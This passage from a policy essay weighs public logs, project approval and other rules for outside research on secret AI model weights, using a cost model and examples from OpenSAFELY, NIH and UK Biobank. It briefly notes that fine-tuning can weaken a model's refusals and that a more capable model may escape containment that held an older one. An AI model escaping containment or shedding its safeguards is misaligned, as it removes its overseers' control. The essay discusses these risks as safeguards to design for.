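American courts face a similar problem with electronic surveillance. If an order becomes public too early, the target can sabotage the investigation, but if everything stays sealed, the public can't tell whether the authorities are abusing their powers. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes one judge's proposal to release some basic facts about each case on a cover sheet. A log for model weights could have a public cover sheet too, with the prompts and code sealed. Under the judge's proposal, though, a court would still decide whether to grant each order.

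### What the law requires

British data protection law requires organisations to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and to have a lawful basis for using it. NHS England therefore couldn't use a log as a substitute for a stated purpose. It might be able to simplify project approval, since stating a lawful purpose is different from getting permission for each project.

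Whether researchers may study a model's weights depends mostly on the owner's terms. No general rule requires them to state a lawful purpose first, as they must for patient records. Other laws still apply, such as those against hacking or making weapons, and a model trained on patient records, like Foresight, may also raise data protection questions.

These terms offer little protection once the weights are public. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites allegations that people used Meta's downloadable models for military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. It suggests letting only credentialed researchers download the riskiest models that have clear scientific value. UK Biobank allowed such downloads of health data, and some of the data ended up online. *Beyond the Binary* also suggests closed environments where researchers can work without getting the raw weights, and UK Biobank's experience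 supports this option much more strongly.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define this in practical terms. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to fill this gap. At the lowest level, evaluators can query the model but get very little information about it. The middle level adds limited access to the model's internals and substantial information about it, and the highest allows full access to activations and fine-tuning. The code of practice puts some pressure on developers to give evaluators access, but it doesn't give every researcher a right to run code.

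A developer could drop project approval without waiting for a minister to change the law, and could bring it back just as quickly after a damaging study. Because the developer controls the approval process, the process protects the developer's interests first. Its approver might care more about a theft that let a rival catch up than about a weapon manual that harmed strangers.

### A rough cost model

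Whether the benefits of project approval outweigh its drawbacks depends on quantities nobody has measured. A simple model can show which matter most, although all its numbers are illustrative.

Suppose a share b of proposed projects is harmful, and each of these would do harm H. Approval stops a share q of them but delays every project, at a cost of c each. A public log deters a share d of them and delays nobody. The expected cost per project is:

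approval: b(1 − q)H + c

log: b(1 − d)H

Approval is therefore better when b(q − d)H > c.

Suppose 1% of 1,000 projects are harmful. If approval stops 80% of the harmful projects and a public log deters 50%, approval prevents eight harms and the log prevents five. Approval delays all 1,000 projects to prevent three more harms, so it is worthwhile only if each harm costs more than about 333 times as much as delaying one project. If each delay costs £5,000, that threshold is about £1.7 million per harm.

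Approvers also turn down good projects by mistake. Suppose they refuse 5% of the 990 good projects, and each refused project would have been worth 100c. The refusals cost another 4,950c, almost five times as much as delay. This brings the total cost of approval to 5,950c, so H must exceed about 1,983c, or £9.9 million.

| Change to the example | H must exceed (delay only) | H must exceed (delay and wrongful refusals) |
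|---|---|---|
| None | 333c | 1,983c |
| The log deters nobody | 125c | 744c |
| The log deters 80%, as many as approval stops | Approval is never worthwhile | Approval is never worthwhile |
| Only 0.1% of projects are harmful | 3,333c | 19,983c |
| The service has a log already and adds approval | 250c | 1,488c |

The last row is closest to OpenSAFELY's position, since OpenSAFELY could keep its log with or without approval. Five harmful projects remain despite the log, and approval stops four of them. This assumes that approvers catch people the log doesn't deter as easily as anyone else. Determined wrongdoers would probably disguise their plans, which would make approval less useful. But a log can't deter someone who doesn't realise that their experiment is dangerous, while a reviewer might warn them.

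The value of d is the hardest to estimate because none of the studies of audits and hospital records measured the effect of a log that replaced permission.

There is a little evidence about b. According to NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*, the agency had approved 42,292 requests for genetic data by July 2018 and identified 38 violations, or about 0.09%. Some of these were errors by data suppliers or software faults rather than misuse by researchers.

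The NIH figure could also be too low for this purpose, because it covers only requests that NIH had approved. If approval had already stopped 80% of the harmful requests, the rate beforehand would have been about 0.45%. NIH may also have missed some violations, since NIH (2025) cites a recommendation by the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies, that NIH should monitor researchers' compliance proactively. Dropping approval could itself raise b by attracting people who wouldn't have applied because they expected a refusal.

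H varies far more than the other quantities. An unauthorised look at a few activations might do almost no harm, while the theft of a frontier model's weights could easily cause more than £9.9 million of damage. Rare disasters can also account for most of the average. If only one harmful project in 100 caused any damage, but that damage was 1,000,000c, the average H would be 10,000c, enough to justify approval in the main example. A single rule for all research on weights would therefore be too strict for some experiments or too lax for others.

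### Five rules for four kinds of work

Suppose a developer runs outside researchers' code on its own computers, knows who the researchers are, and has contracts with their employers. It could adopt any of five rules:

- Log only: researchers run what they like, and the public can read the log.
- Standing approval for low-risk classes: the developer approves a type of work once, and any project that fits can start immediately.
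- Notice period: researchers announce their plan and can start after, say, two weeks unless someone with the power to stop them objects.
- Approval plus log: someone must approve each project, as on OpenSAFELY, and the public can read the log.
- Sealed log read by an auditor: nobody approves projects, but an independent auditor reads the full record soon after each run and can suspend the researcher.

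The table shows where each rule would be adequate. These verdicts are judgments, since nobody has tested the rules on secret weights.

| Rule | Reading internal activations | Fine-tuning | Testing dangerous capabilities | Exporting large outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | Only if the model's design is public | No | No | No |
| Standing approval | Yes, the best choice | Only with data someone has vetted | Only to repeat an approved test | No |
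| Notice period | Yes, but needlessly slow | Only if someone must read the plan | No | Only if someone checks the files |
| Approval plus log | Yes, but needlessly strict | Yes | Yes, if the details stay sealed | Yes, with approval of each release |
| Sealed log | Yes | No | No | No |

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it runs. Reading them in an unaltered model, on ordinary text, should do little harm if the outputs stay small. The main risk is to confidential details of the model's design. Charnock and colleagues say even partial access to a model's internals may reveal these. A log is enough if the design is already public, but otherwise publishing the analysis code could reveal it.

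Standing approval avoids that problem. The developer can decide once which model version researchers may use, which safeguards apply and how much output researchers may get, and software can enforce those limits without anyone reading each application. A sealed log would also protect the design, but it would take up an auditor's time. A notice period or individual approval would delay every study and prevent very little harm.

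Fine-tuning is riskier because it creates a new model. Under a log-only rule, someone could create a model without safeguards before anyone read the log entry, and a fingerprint of the training data wouldn't show what the model had learned from it. Standing approval could cover datasets that a reviewer had already read, since software can match their fingerprints. The new weights should still stay inside the environment, because fine-tuning even on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, as Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023.

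For fine-tuning on new data, a notice period works only if a named person has to read the plan and the data. Otherwise a project could go ahead because nobody looked. Individual approval is safer because the researcher can't start until someone approves the project. An auditor with a sealed log would see the data only after training. The developer could lock the new model until the auditor had finished, but then the auditor would in effect be approving its use.

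Tests of dangerous capabilities can produce harmful material on the first run, so reading a sealed log afterwards would be too late to prevent it. A public log of the prompts could help others produce the same material. A notice period would publicize the experiment in advance, and a lack of objections is a poor reason to run it. These tests need a reviewer who can ask beforehand whether the test is necessary and the containment adequate, and an auditor who can later compare the full record with the plan. The public log should contain only basic facts about the test.

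Standing approval could still let a team repeat an approved test on a minor update to the same model. For a much more capable model, somebody should check the containment again, because the new model may be able to escape from an environment that held the old one.

For large exports, the files matter more than the project's purpose, because a well-meaning researcher can release too much by accident. Neither a public log nor a sealed one can bring the files back. Standing approval could cover small releases, with a limit on each researcher's total, but not large ones. A notice period would work if the developer held the files until someone had checked them. Approving each release is the clearest rule, and OpenSAFELY's output checkers already work this way. It is also less disruptive than delaying the whole project, since the researcher can keep working inside the environment while waiting.

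### Who should decide on the riskier projects

Most fine-tuning, dangerous capability tests and large exports would still need someone's permission, so the worry that developers will refuse critical research remains. Under the cost model, fairer decisions may be worth more than faster ones. Halving wrongful refusals, from 5% to 2.5%, would lower the threshold H must exceed from 1,983c to about 1,158c, while removing all delay without changing refusals would lower it only to 1,650c.

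An outside panel could make decisions fairer by hearing appeals. It could resemble the committee in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, with independent members and a right to challenge its decisions. The panel would need to see confidential details, which developers would resist because they already fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Confidentiality agreements could reduce that risk, and the panel could judge whether a refusal was reasonable without access to the weights.

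Developers could also publish their refusals. According to NDTV, METR has proposed that developers be open about limits on access and about redactions. A register of refused projects would extend this openness to applicants who were denied access. Each entry could give the proposal's subject, the date and the general reason for refusal, and omit the applicant's name on request. Outsiders could then see, without reading any code, whether a developer often cited security when refusing studies of its own failures but approved equally risky work on other subjects.

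A developer could still ignore the panel or leave refusals off the register. Applicants could expose missing refusals by publishing their own rejection letters, unless the developer had made them sign a confidentiality agreement before applying. Making the panel's decisions binding would take a contract or a law. European regulators could start by spelling out what "appropriate" access means, including how an evaluator can challenge a refusal.
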